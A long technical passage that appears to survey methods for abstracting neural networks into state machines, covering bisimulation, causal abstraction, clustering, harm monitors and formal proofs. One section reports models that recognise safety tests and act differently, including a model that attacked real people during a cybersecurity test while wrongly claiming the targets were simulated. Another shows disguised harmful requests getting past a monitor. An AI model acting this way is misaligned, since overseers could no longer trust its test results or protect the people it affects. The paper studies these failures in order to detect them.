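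*Markovian Circuit Tracing* has other limits, most of which X acknowledges. X gave k-means the true number of hidden states and used the true labels to match groups to states. The networks were tiny, with only five per version, and the analysis covered one site. X added the untrained control for transitions and the loss-based test of earlier groups after seeing the original results. The same pattern did appear with a second set of transition probabilities, where the scores were 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466. X says the results do not support describing today's large language models as state machines.

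### Causal abstraction

Swapping and forcing are both examples of an *intervention*, which fixes part of a system at a chosen value and lets the rest run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use interventions to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention I under consideration,

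τ(network run under I) = algorithm run under ω(I).

We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm. If the abstraction is faithful, both routes give the same answer, and mathematicians say the operations *commute*.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task first checks each pair separately, storing the results as Y₁ and Y₂, and then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂. To test whether a network works this way, we can use an *interchange intervention*, which sets some neurons to the values they take on a different input:

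1. Run the network on pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, and record the neurons that are supposed to hold Y₂. The second pair matches here, so Y₂ is true.
3. Run it on the original shapes again, but set those neurons to the recorded values.

Both Y₁ and Y₂ should now be true, so the algorithm predicts that the answer changes to "true". Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes every such test. Trained networks rarely pass them all, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of these interventions for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

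An abstract model built from groups fits this framework. To build one, the researcher ignores everything except the recorded vector, treats that vector as one variable, and merges its values into groups. Geiger and colleagues show that every abstraction they call "constructive" consists of these three operations.

The commuting condition is also closely related to bisimulation. Suppose a network is deterministic once we know its input. Write δ(h, x) for the complete state that follows h on input x, and δ̂ for the corresponding rule in the abstract model. If the grouping is a bisimulation, then

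φ(δ(h, x)) = δ̂(φ(h), x).

The condition requires that taking a step and then finding the group give the same result as finding the group and then taking a step. Two states in the same group must therefore move to the same group on every input, which is the transition condition of bisimulation. Applying the condition repeatedly covers all later steps. So the two standards agree if the groups preserve outputs and labels and the only interventions replace the complete state with another state that the network can reach.

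If an algorithm has several variables, causal abstraction requires the right result when we change Y₂ and leave Y₁ alone, whereas bisimulation of complete states places no requirements on separate parts. However, Geiger and colleagues' theory leaves out probability, which bisimulation handles directly.

Approximate causal abstraction, like transition error, can be measured by the average error or the largest. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over a chosen set of interventions, so it can hide a rare failure such as D. Geiger and colleagues also describe a version by Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest error, and note that some kinds of input may require a perfectly faithful account for safety reasons.

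Chan and colleagues introduced a related method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a test based on "behavior-preserving resampling interventions". The researcher replaces activations with others that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the network behaves the same way.

For a grouping, this could mean replacing the complete state at every step with a random member of its group. If we draw members in proportion to how often the network visits them, the altered network follows exactly the abstract model's transition probabilities, because those are averages over the group's members with the same weights. Comparing its output with the original network's then shows what the grouping has lost.

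### When the map can be any function

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers usually let the map recombine the neurons before looking for the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this recombination can be any reversible function. They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

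- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer gives different inputs different vectors;
- every layer has some vector that produces each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem works because each vector identifies the input it came from. A complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from that input. When we change one of those variables, the map can convert the new values into a vector that makes the network give the required output. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input.

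The maps worked even for networks that couldn't do the task. With the shape-matching algorithm, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". A language model with 410 million parameters started to get these right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy both before and throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely.

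One reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and found that it failed on another, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. They consider generalisation important but not a complete answer, because the maps in other experiments worked on unseen test data.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that claims about which computation a physical system performs become trivial if the mapping is loose enough. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, but they argue that such a claim is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do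 this. As evidence that simpler maps can, they cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Another response is to restrict the map in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This rules out maps that perform the whole computation themselves, but it may also miss structure that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks.

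For groups of complete states, the objection means that a grouping can be an exact bisimulation no matter how the network computes its outputs. Suppose different texts always lead to different complete states, and some automaton gives the same output as the network on every text. A flexible enough φ could work out the text from the internal state, run the automaton on it, and use the automaton's state as the group. This grouping is an exact bisimulation, and the automaton correctly describes the network's behaviour, but the fit gives no evidence that the network uses similar states internally.

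K-means is much less flexible than a large encoder, so the objection applies less to its groups. But a researcher who tries many layers and values of k and reports only the best result gains some of the same flexibility. Testing the final choice on data not used in the search guards against this.

Even careful work may not produce a single explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that published apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be causal and to make predictions that could turn out false. An abstract model that only summarises past recordings meets neither requirement.

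### Comparing histories instead of internal states

A researcher can also test for states without looking inside the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with tests based on Myhill-Nerode equivalence. They assumed that a known finite automaton describes the correct sequences, and asked two questions about a trained model:

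- If two histories lead to the same state of the automaton, does the model allow the same continuations after both? They call this *compression*.
- If two histories lead to different states, does the model allow the continuations that tell those states apart, and only after the correct history? They call this *distinction*.

Checking only the next token can miss serious errors. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full. Two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move becomes illegal in one but not the other.

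The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The researchers trained transformers on lists of turns from shortest routes, shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. The models almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear function could recover the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time, but the results of the new tests were less favourable.

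| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of continuations that truly distinguish two histories which the model also uses to tell them apart. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct. An untrained transformer scored 0 on all three new measures. The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. A machine that merged those routes would therefore misrepresent the model, even though it would describe the city accurately.

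The scores depend on what counts as allowing a continuation. In the taxi experiment, every token in the continuation had to have a probability above 0.01. A turn with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another therefore counts as a difference, although the behaviour is nearly the same. Total variation distance would give a more graded comparison. Training on shortest routes also discourages models from giving much probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so these models may score badly partly because the test requires them to allow such turns.

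Vafa and colleagues found similar problems with the board game Othello and with seating puzzles. A model trained on championship Othello games did badly on both tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The language models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

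The same method can test an abstract model without changing any activations. The researcher picks two histories that φ puts in the same group, continues both with the same inputs, and compares the network's output probabilities over several steps. The network produces both internal states naturally, so the test avoids the problem of unnatural vectors. The comparison also covers the complete state, including any part the researcher didn't record.

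The taxi models show why such differences matter in practice. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

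## Checking that rare and safety-relevant states are kept apart

A grouping can pass most tests on average and still hide the only path to harm. This usually happens because the dangerous state is rare, the recordings lack the input that triggers it, or the network's inputs change after the researcher has formed the groups.

K-means merges D with A partly because D is rare, and the mistake barely changes an average loss. The problem is worse if the recordings contain no input that sends the network from A to D. They then contain only A, B1 and B2, and k-means with k = 2 returns {A} and {B1, B2}, which is an exact bisimulation of everything recorded. If D occurs later, k-means still assigns it to the nearest centre, which is A's, and it assigns the harmful state F to {B1, B2}. The abstract model gives harm a probability of zero, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

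An alarm for states that lie too far from their group's centre would miss D if it used one threshold for all groups. B1 and B2 each lie 1 unit from their group's centre, so the threshold has to allow at least that distance, and D is exactly 1 unit from A. The alarm would catch F, at a distance of about 4.5, but by then the harm has happened. A separate threshold for each group would catch D here, because every recorded visit to A's group lies exactly at its centre. In a real network, ordinary variation around A could easily be wide enough that the threshold would have to allow D too.

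A rare state can become common when the inputs change, for example when an attacker finds the input that leads to D. The change can also expose features that the groups leave out and the network uses only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, simplified one part of each, and checked whether the simplified model still behaved like the original. Their main task used nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The 200,000 training sentences were nested at most 10 deep. The networks had two layers with one attention head each. They seemed to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it to find the matching bracket in the second.

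The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They ran k-means separately on the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, and replaced each key and query with the nearest centre.
- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions in which they varied most.
- They put all the attention on the highest-scoring position. This "one-hot" version needs no data.

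They then measured how often each simplified network made the same prediction as the original, and how much its attention pattern differed. Each test set had 20,000 sentences.

| Test sentences | Accuracy of the original | Clustered and projected versions | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | Perfect | Close to the original | Close to the original |
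| New structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly less close | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Clearly less close | Less close, and slightly more accurate than the original |

Projecting onto only four of the 32 dimensions gave a simplified network that agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, the simplified network departed considerably from the original, which continued to do well, so someone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

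The errors suggest why. The number of positions between two matching brackets is always even, and whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The simplified versions kept this feature but lost some finer information about depth, so they tended to pick a position that was off by an even number. With eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. With k-means set to 16 clusters, most corresponded to particular depths, but a few could cause a depth to be confused with one two levels away.

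The one-hot version erred in the other direction, succeeding on some deep sentences where the original failed. The original sometimes gave most attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention removed that excess. This error is more dangerous for an auditor, because testing the simplified network would miss those failures in the real one.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Here they simplified one head at a time, using only projections. Where the original model was right, the simplified networks agreed with it more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names copied from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to help with copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java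 and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help predict brackets.

On a further task, translating simple instructions into commands, clustering and projection did as well on new combinations of words as on familiar ones, but slightly worse on longer sequences. So whether the gap appears depends on how the new inputs differ from the old.

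These networks were all small, and the experiments don't test an abstract model's transitions, because keys and queries are not complete states. They do test a step that such models share, choosing centres from one sample of inputs and using them on another. Fitting the centres to more varied inputs might close part of the gap. But k-means and projection favour whatever varies most, so they can still lose a feature that is weakly represented and matters only occasionally. The researcher should decide in advance which kinds of new input matter, such as other languages or longer conversations, and measure agreement on each separately.

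### Evaluation awareness as a hidden distinction

Safety tests are a natural source of recordings because their designers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. But a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a grouping fitted to test transcripts can fail to separate the model's states during tests from its states in ordinary use.

Suppose that in 96% of test transcripts, a model considers that it may be in a test. It never misbehaves in those, but it misbehaves in 5% of the others. The overall rate is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, so an abstract model that merges the two situations will predict misbehaviour in one case in 500. If the thought of a test never arises in ordinary use, the true rate there is one in 20. A thousand test transcripts would include only about 40 without the thought, about two of them with misbehaviour, so k-means would be unlikely to give those 40 their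 own cluster.

Real models do recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked recognising a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The paper argues that Anthropic nevertheless gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

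A label based only on a model's written reasoning could miss the distinction that drives its behaviour. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

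A researcher can check for the problem by recording ordinary use as well as tests, and counting each group's transitions separately in the two sets. If a group leads to different next groups in the two sets on the same inputs, it combines states that behave differently, and the researcher should add "appears to recognise a test" as a label. If the groups visited in ordinary use hardly occur in the tests, the test transcripts are the wrong data for building the machine.

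### Reserving groups for labels

Clustering the states with each label separately guarantees that F never shares a group with a harmless state. It does nothing for D, whose own output is harmless. To separate D, the researcher has to carry the label backwards, as partition refinement does:

1. Put the states with each label in groups of their own.
2. For each remaining state, estimate the chance that a harmful label appears within the next n steps, by restoring the state and continuing the run many times.
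3. Divide the states into bands by this chance, for example below 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.5, and above 0.5.
4. Run k-means within each band, and repeat with a larger n if harm can take longer to develop.

With n = 1, D has a chance of 1 and A, B1 and B2 have a chance of 0, so D gets its own group even though it lies next to A. The second step takes the most work. A few continuations are enough to find a state like D, but finding a state that leads to harm once in a thousand times takes thousands of continuations. The continuations also have to include the inputs that could trigger the harm.

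### How many steps are enough

No method can give a group to a state that never appears in the recordings. If a state accounts for a share p of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of missing it in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For δ = 0.05, this is about 3/p. One visit reveals little about where a state leads, so the table also gives the number of steps needed for a 95% chance of at least ten visits.

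| Share of steps | Steps for one visit | Steps for ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, like D | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.57 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 157 million |

By the same formula, if 10,000 independent conversations contain no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 conversations, or 300 in a million. Steps within one conversation are not independent, so it is safer to count conversations rather than steps if the danger depends on how a conversation begins. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If the trigger never occurs in such inputs, p is zero and no sample of them is large enough to include it.

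Researchers can reduce the amount of data needed by oversampling, which means deliberately supplying inputs that are likely to reach the rare state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* for strings of letters with balanced parentheses, which random typing rarely produces. They wrote a program to generate valid strings, then made small edits to get similar-looking invalid ones.

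In the five-state example, suppose the researcher raises the chance of moving from A to D from 0.002 to 0.2. D's share of steps rises from 0.001 to 0.09, and about 170 steps are enough for ten visits. The researcher then has to correct the counts by weighting each trip through D as 0.002/0.2 = 0.01 of a trip, and every other trip as 0.998/0.8, or about 1.25. Without these weights, the abstract model would overstate the probability of the path to harm by a factor of 100.

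Oversampling does not fix k-means. Even if F has its own group and the other states share three, D would have to be about 500 times as common as A before k-means separated them, because B1 and B2 lie further apart than A and D do. The extra visits help methods that use behavioural data, such as one that splits a group only after recording enough conflicting transitions.

### Splitting a group when a counterexample appears

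Weiss and colleagues also devised a search that finds faulty groups without depending on how often a state occurs. It applies to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings, and it uses L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions:

1. L\* asks the network to classify selected strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. With all the network's internal states in one group at first, the program explores the automaton and the grouped network side by side, trying every input symbol from each new group.
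3. If the automaton and the network classify a string differently, L\* receives that string as a counterexample and revises the automaton.
4. If two strings lead to the same group but to different automaton states, the program finds a continuation that separates those automaton states, and runs both extended strings through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either, L\* receives the string. If it is right about both, the network itself treats the two states differently, so the program splits the group.
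5. The exploration starts again, until it finds no conflict or runs out of time.

Each split normally adds one group, but the first adds more by cutting along several neurons at once, so that the search doesn't stop at a machine that is too simple. Unlike in k-means, every split is based on a specific pair of strings that the network treats differently. In the five-state example, the search would reach D as soon as it tried the rare input at A, even if that input almost never occurs in use. One more step would show that D leads to x and A does not.

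On balanced parentheses, automata extracted using a guided search for counterexamples agreed with two networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled nesting up to depth 8. When the search used random strings instead, agreement was 87% and 94% for the two networks, and the automata reached only depths 2 and 3. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly followed the rule to depth 3. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

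The contrast was sharper for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found misclassified strings within seconds, including "25.net", which the network accepted although it has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string, even though half the data it clustered came from valid addresses, so balancing the data did not prevent this failure.

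A search by this method that ends without conflict does not prove that the automaton and the network agree everywhere. When a network's behaviour is complicated, the automaton grows without becoming accurate. For the email network, it had 134 states after about three minutes, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The method also has trouble with large vocabularies. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), it timed out on networks that classify film reviews, where the smaller vocabulary had about 21,000 words.

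With a language model, the researcher can apply the same principle without an exhaustive search. If two histories in a group lead to clearly different outputs on the same inputs, that is a reason to split the group. The inputs should include the most dangerous ones the researcher can find, because randomly chosen inputs are likely to miss rare behaviour.

### Monitors built from clustered states

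Some researchers use clustered states to flag problems instead of explaining a network. Dong and colleagues used them to look for texts altered to mislead a classifier. *DEEPSEER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is a related tool that helps people find a network's faults. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to language models, and *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026) narrowed it to harmful requests and answers.

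| System | Networks | How it forms states | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LSTMs and GRUs that classify text | K-means with 2 to 10 clusters, then merging of histories with similar futures | How strongly the machine supports the network's verdict |
| DeepSeer (Wang and colleagues) | GRUs that classify text | 40 overlapping Gaussian clouds fitted to 20 directions | Nothing; it displays the states to a person |
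| LUNA (Song and colleagues) | Three open language models | Several ways of reducing and dividing the space, then a Markov or hidden Markov model | How well the texts in each state met a standard such as truthfulness |
| ReGA (Wei and colleagues) | Six open language models | K-means with 32 clusters on 8 safety-related directions | How safe each state is, and how usual each transition is |

Most of the results use the AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

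Dong and colleagues turn each training text into a sequence of clusters that ends with the text's label, and arrange these sequences in a tree. They merge two nodes if both end in the same cluster and their possible futures have similar probabilities. One cluster can therefore become several states with different histories, and each label gets its own end state. The test for merging is most lenient for rarely visited nodes, so a rare history is easily merged into a common one.

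The detection test mixed 1,000 ordinary film reviews with 1,000 slightly altered ones. An alteration that barely changes a verdict should leave the machine undecided between the labels, so the test treats indecision as a sign of alteration. With two clusters, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. With eight or ten, it was about 0.85 on one set of reviews and 0.93 on the other. These results are encouraging because the machines were built without altered texts, but a single tool made all the alterations. An attack that pushed the network firmly towards the wrong label might not leave the machine undecided.

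DeepSeer has no detector and no tests on attacks. Its predictions matched the network's on 99.88% of test texts for toxic comments, 97.04% for insincere questions and 85.59% for news topics. Only 7,938 of the 100,000 training comments were toxic, so if the test set and the network's predictions had a similar balance, labelling every comment harmless would already match the network about 92% of the time. In a study with 28 participants, those who used DeepSeer correctly explained 4.3 of five errors on average, compared with 1.9 for users of a standard tool. DeepSeer's states still mix different predictions; at one of them, the network's running prediction was "toxic" on 39,948 visits and "harmless" on 5,046.

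Song and colleagues tried 180 settings on seven datasets to detect false answers, unusual writing styles and inputs altered to mislead the model. The highest AUC for altered inputs was 0.83, but a researcher who chooses one setting in advance should not expect to match it. Wei and colleagues say that LUNA needs from hundreds to millions of states.

### ReGA on familiar and disguised requests

ReGA reduces the number of states by first discarding most of each activation vector. Wei and colleagues run a language model on safe and harmful texts, take the activations at its middle layer, and keep the 8 directions in which they vary most. They use 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, and the same numbers of full conversations. K-means then groups the reduced activations into 32 states. A state's safety score is the share of safe texts among its members. A transition's score is its probability in safe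 texts, so a transition that is rare in safe texts counts as suspicious. The monitor adds up the scores of the last three states and the two transitions between them, and blocks the text if the total is too low.

The table gives averages over the six models. The balanced threshold gives the highest accuracy on the fitting data, and the lenient one is low enough to accept all the safe texts in that data.

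| Test texts | Measure | Balanced threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts from other datasets | Share blocked | 87% | 83% |
| Ordinary texts from other datasets | Share accepted | 97% | 99% |
| Harmful requests disguised by attackers | Share blocked | 35% | 27% |
| The most varied set of disguised requests | Share blocked | 14% | 9% |

On new texts from the datasets used for fitting, the AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. At either threshold, the monitor misses most disguised requests, though the paper describes its protection against them as useful. Results also varied with the kind of harm, from 76% of requests on inappropriate topics to 36% of requests for unqualified advice. The fitting data contained plainly worded harmful requests, so the disguised ones are an example of a trigger missing from the recordings. Adding them would probably help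 with those disguises, but not necessarily with new ones.

Even the good results look weaker when harm is rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 is harmful. At the balanced threshold, the monitor would correctly block 0.87 texts per 1,000 and wrongly block about 30, so fewer than 3% of the texts it blocked would be harmful. The AUC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common harm is.

### Detecting harm and describing the network

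A monitor can detect harm well without describing the network that produces it. In the five-state example, a monitor that flags only D predicts every harmful output one step ahead with no false alarms, but it gives no information about how the network moves between A, B1 and B2. Conversely, the exact bisimulation built without a harm label predicts every output correctly but can't identify the harmful state.

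Dong and colleagues also found no clear relation between how well a machine matched the network's verdicts and how well it detected altered texts. Song and colleagues compared 12 measures of a machine's quality and found that they related to detection in different ways. Wei and colleagues used only eight groups on two directions to sort one language model's prompts with an AUC of 0.988, but eight groups can't faithfully describe everything a language model does next.

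Agreement between verdicts is weak evidence of faithfulness too. Dong and colleagues' machines receive the clusters that the network visited, including the last one, from which the network computes its verdict. A machine can match the verdict from that cluster alone, even if its transitions are wrong. Adding the scores of ReGA's transitions to its state scores raised the average AUC on prompts from 0.920 to 0.975, so the transitions carry information. But they come only from safe texts, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether they predict the next group. A low transition score doesn't always mean abnormal behaviour. If a safe state has ten equally likely successors, every move from it scores only 0.1.

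A researcher who wants a monitor should therefore test it on new kinds of attack and measure its false alarms when harmful texts appear at a realistic rate. To present the same groups as an account of the network, the researcher must also show that the groups predict the network's next steps on harmful texts, and that swapping states within a group leaves later outputs unchanged.

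## What a guarantee about the groups says about the network

Groups that work as a monitor may still describe the network badly. People use "describe" for several different claims, and the table lists five of them, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Premise most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The groups are a useful description | People who use them do some task better than people who don't | A comparison with a simpler description, such as the current word |
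| They predict the network's outputs on this data | Agreement on fresh runs, well above the score for always guessing the commonest output | That a rare output counts for enough to affect the score |
| They predict its dynamics | Accurate predictions of the next group, which earlier groups don't improve | That all members of a group move alike |
| The network uses them | Swaps and other interventions, with the wrong group as a control | That the altered states are ones the network can reach |
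| A safety property of the abstract model holds of the network | Preserved labels, and an error bound smaller than the safety margin | That the bound covers this network on the inputs it will meet |

Researchers often support a claim with evidence for a weaker one. In the five-state example, the groups {A, D}, {B1, B2}, {F} give the right output at every step, which fully supports the second claim. The third claim is false for these groups, because D always leads to F and A never does.

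The last claim doesn't depend on the fourth. A flexible enough abstraction map can produce an exact bisimulation, whose safety properties all carry over, even if the network stores nothing that resembles the groups.

### When a safety property carries over

A program called a model checker can calculate the chance of an event in a small machine, such as a harmful output within 100 steps, over every path the machine can take. The answer is exact for the abstract model. For the network, it gives

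chance in the network ≤ chance in the abstract model + largest possible error.

Suppose the acceptable chance of harm is 5% and the model checker computes a 1% chance. The property carries over to the network if the error is below four percentage points. For n = 100, the worst-case bound 1 − (1 − εₜ)ⁿ guarantees this only if the transition gap εₜ is below about 0.0004.

An average transition loss can't replace the worst-case gap if the claim concerns particular states. For example, the property "the chance of harm at the next step never exceeds 1%" holds in the k-means machine {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F}, where the highest such chance is 0.2%. The property is false in the network, where the chance at D is 100%, even though the label on F is intact and the average loss is tiny.

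Sometimes the guarantee concerns a different network. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* presents a method intended to let model checkers work on trained controllers. Its theorem compares the behaviour of a simplified policy, which receives only the group as input, in the real environment and in the abstract model. Suppose one group contains every state in which a cart is between one and three metres from a wall. The simplified policy brakes throughout the group, and the model checker finds that the cart almost never hits the wall. The original network may wait until the cart is 1.5 metres away, and the theorem doesn't show that it will stop in time. An engineer can solve this by deploying the simplified policy, or by showing separately that the original takes nearly the same actions. The problem doesn't arise in the five-state example, where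 the researcher groups the states of the network itself.

The same theorem assumes that the abstraction map preserves labels. With k = 3, k-means puts F in a group with B2, which accounts for 99.6% of that group's steps. If a researcher labels each group by its most common member, this group will be labelled harmless, and a model checker will then prove that the machine never does harm, even though F is harmful. If the researcher instead labels a group harmful whenever any member is, the model checker will report harm on a quarter of all steps, which is far too high but safer than missing the harm.

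An abstract model can prove that the network never does harm even if it overstates what the network can do. The model must allow every move the network can make and label a group harmful if any member is. If no path in the model then leads to a harmful group, the network can't do harm. Recorded runs can't establish that the model allows every move, because they show only the moves that occurred on the inputs the researcher tried. The simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied had the same limitation, matching the originals on familiar sentences but not on new ones. A guarantee for all inputs has to come from the network's weights.

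### A proof from the weights

The one-neuron network h = tanh(2x + 2h′) is simple enough for such a proof. Let c be the positive number for which c = tanh(2c), about 0.9575. Four checks are enough:

- From state 0, the input 0 leaves the state at 0.
- From state 0, the input 1 moves it to tanh(2) = 0.964, which is above c.
- From any state of at least c, the input 0 moves it to at least tanh(2c) = c, because tanh never decreases.
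- From any state of at least c, the input 1 moves it higher still.

The network's state is therefore always either 0 or in the interval from c to 1, and these two groups form an exact bisimulation. The two-state automaton agrees with the network on every string, however long, and the proof uses no recordings.

Whether the proof works depends on the choice of groups. A cut at 0.5 sorts all the recorded states correctly, but the proof would fail for the lower half, because a run of 0s moves a state such as 0.001 out of that half.

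### Merging neurons instead of states

Much of the work on guarantees derived from a network's weights concerns feedforward networks, which process an input once, layer by layer. If we write recorded activations as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each step, clustering internal states groups the columns and produces a machine with a few states. The methods below mostly group the rows instead, which produces a smaller network.

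Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, groups two neurons in a layer if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, one neuron may receive weights 1 and 3 from a group of two neurons, while another receives 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, and the two neurons in the earlier group always have equal activations, so the two later neurons do too. Probabilistic bisimulation similarly adds up outgoing probabilities. Merging each group gives a smaller network with exactly the same output on every input, and a version of partition refinement finds the smallest such network.

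Few trained networks contain neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also allows the biases and totals to differ by up to δ. There may then be no single best grouping. If three neurons have totals of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the middle one can join either of the others, but all three can't merge. For activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, the output error after k layers is at most

b × [(2a)ᵏ − 1] / (2a − 1)

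where a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. The other factor is b = (pM + 1)δ, where p is the largest number of groups in a layer and M is the largest activation in either network. With six layers, 100 neurons in each and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 10 and the bound is about 3.4 million times b. Guaranteeing an output error below 1 would take a δ under 0.0000003, which is almost the exact version again.

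The published theorem has 2/a where the derivation gives 2a. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, correct this and provide the first implementation of the weight-based method. They compare it with merging neurons that have similar activations on a sample of inputs. On handwritten-digit networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, their own activation-based method removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for the weight-based method. Part of the difference arises because their method replaces each removed neuron with a weighted combination of others instead of a single representative. But an older activation-based method that uses single representatives also did better than the weight-based one.

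The activation-based guarantee is narrower, since Chau and colleagues' error theorem holds only for the sampled inputs. On new images, typical errors were very small, but a few neurons had larger errors than on any image in the sample. The researchers note that errors in practice are much smaller than the worst-case bounds, and that no current theory uses this fact.

### Proofs that fail to transfer

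The older method, *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), describes each neuron by its activations on a set of inputs and groups the neurons with k-means. It keeps one neuron per cluster, which takes over the outgoing weights of the others. The method could remove a larger share of the neurons from wider networks. In six-layer networks, with accuracy falling by at most one percentage point, it removed 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50 and 61.7% when each had 1,000.

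They then tried to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an image can alter the network's answer. For a network with six layers of 300 neurons, a standard verification tool proved this for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The table shows how many proofs they could transfer from a reduced network back to the original.

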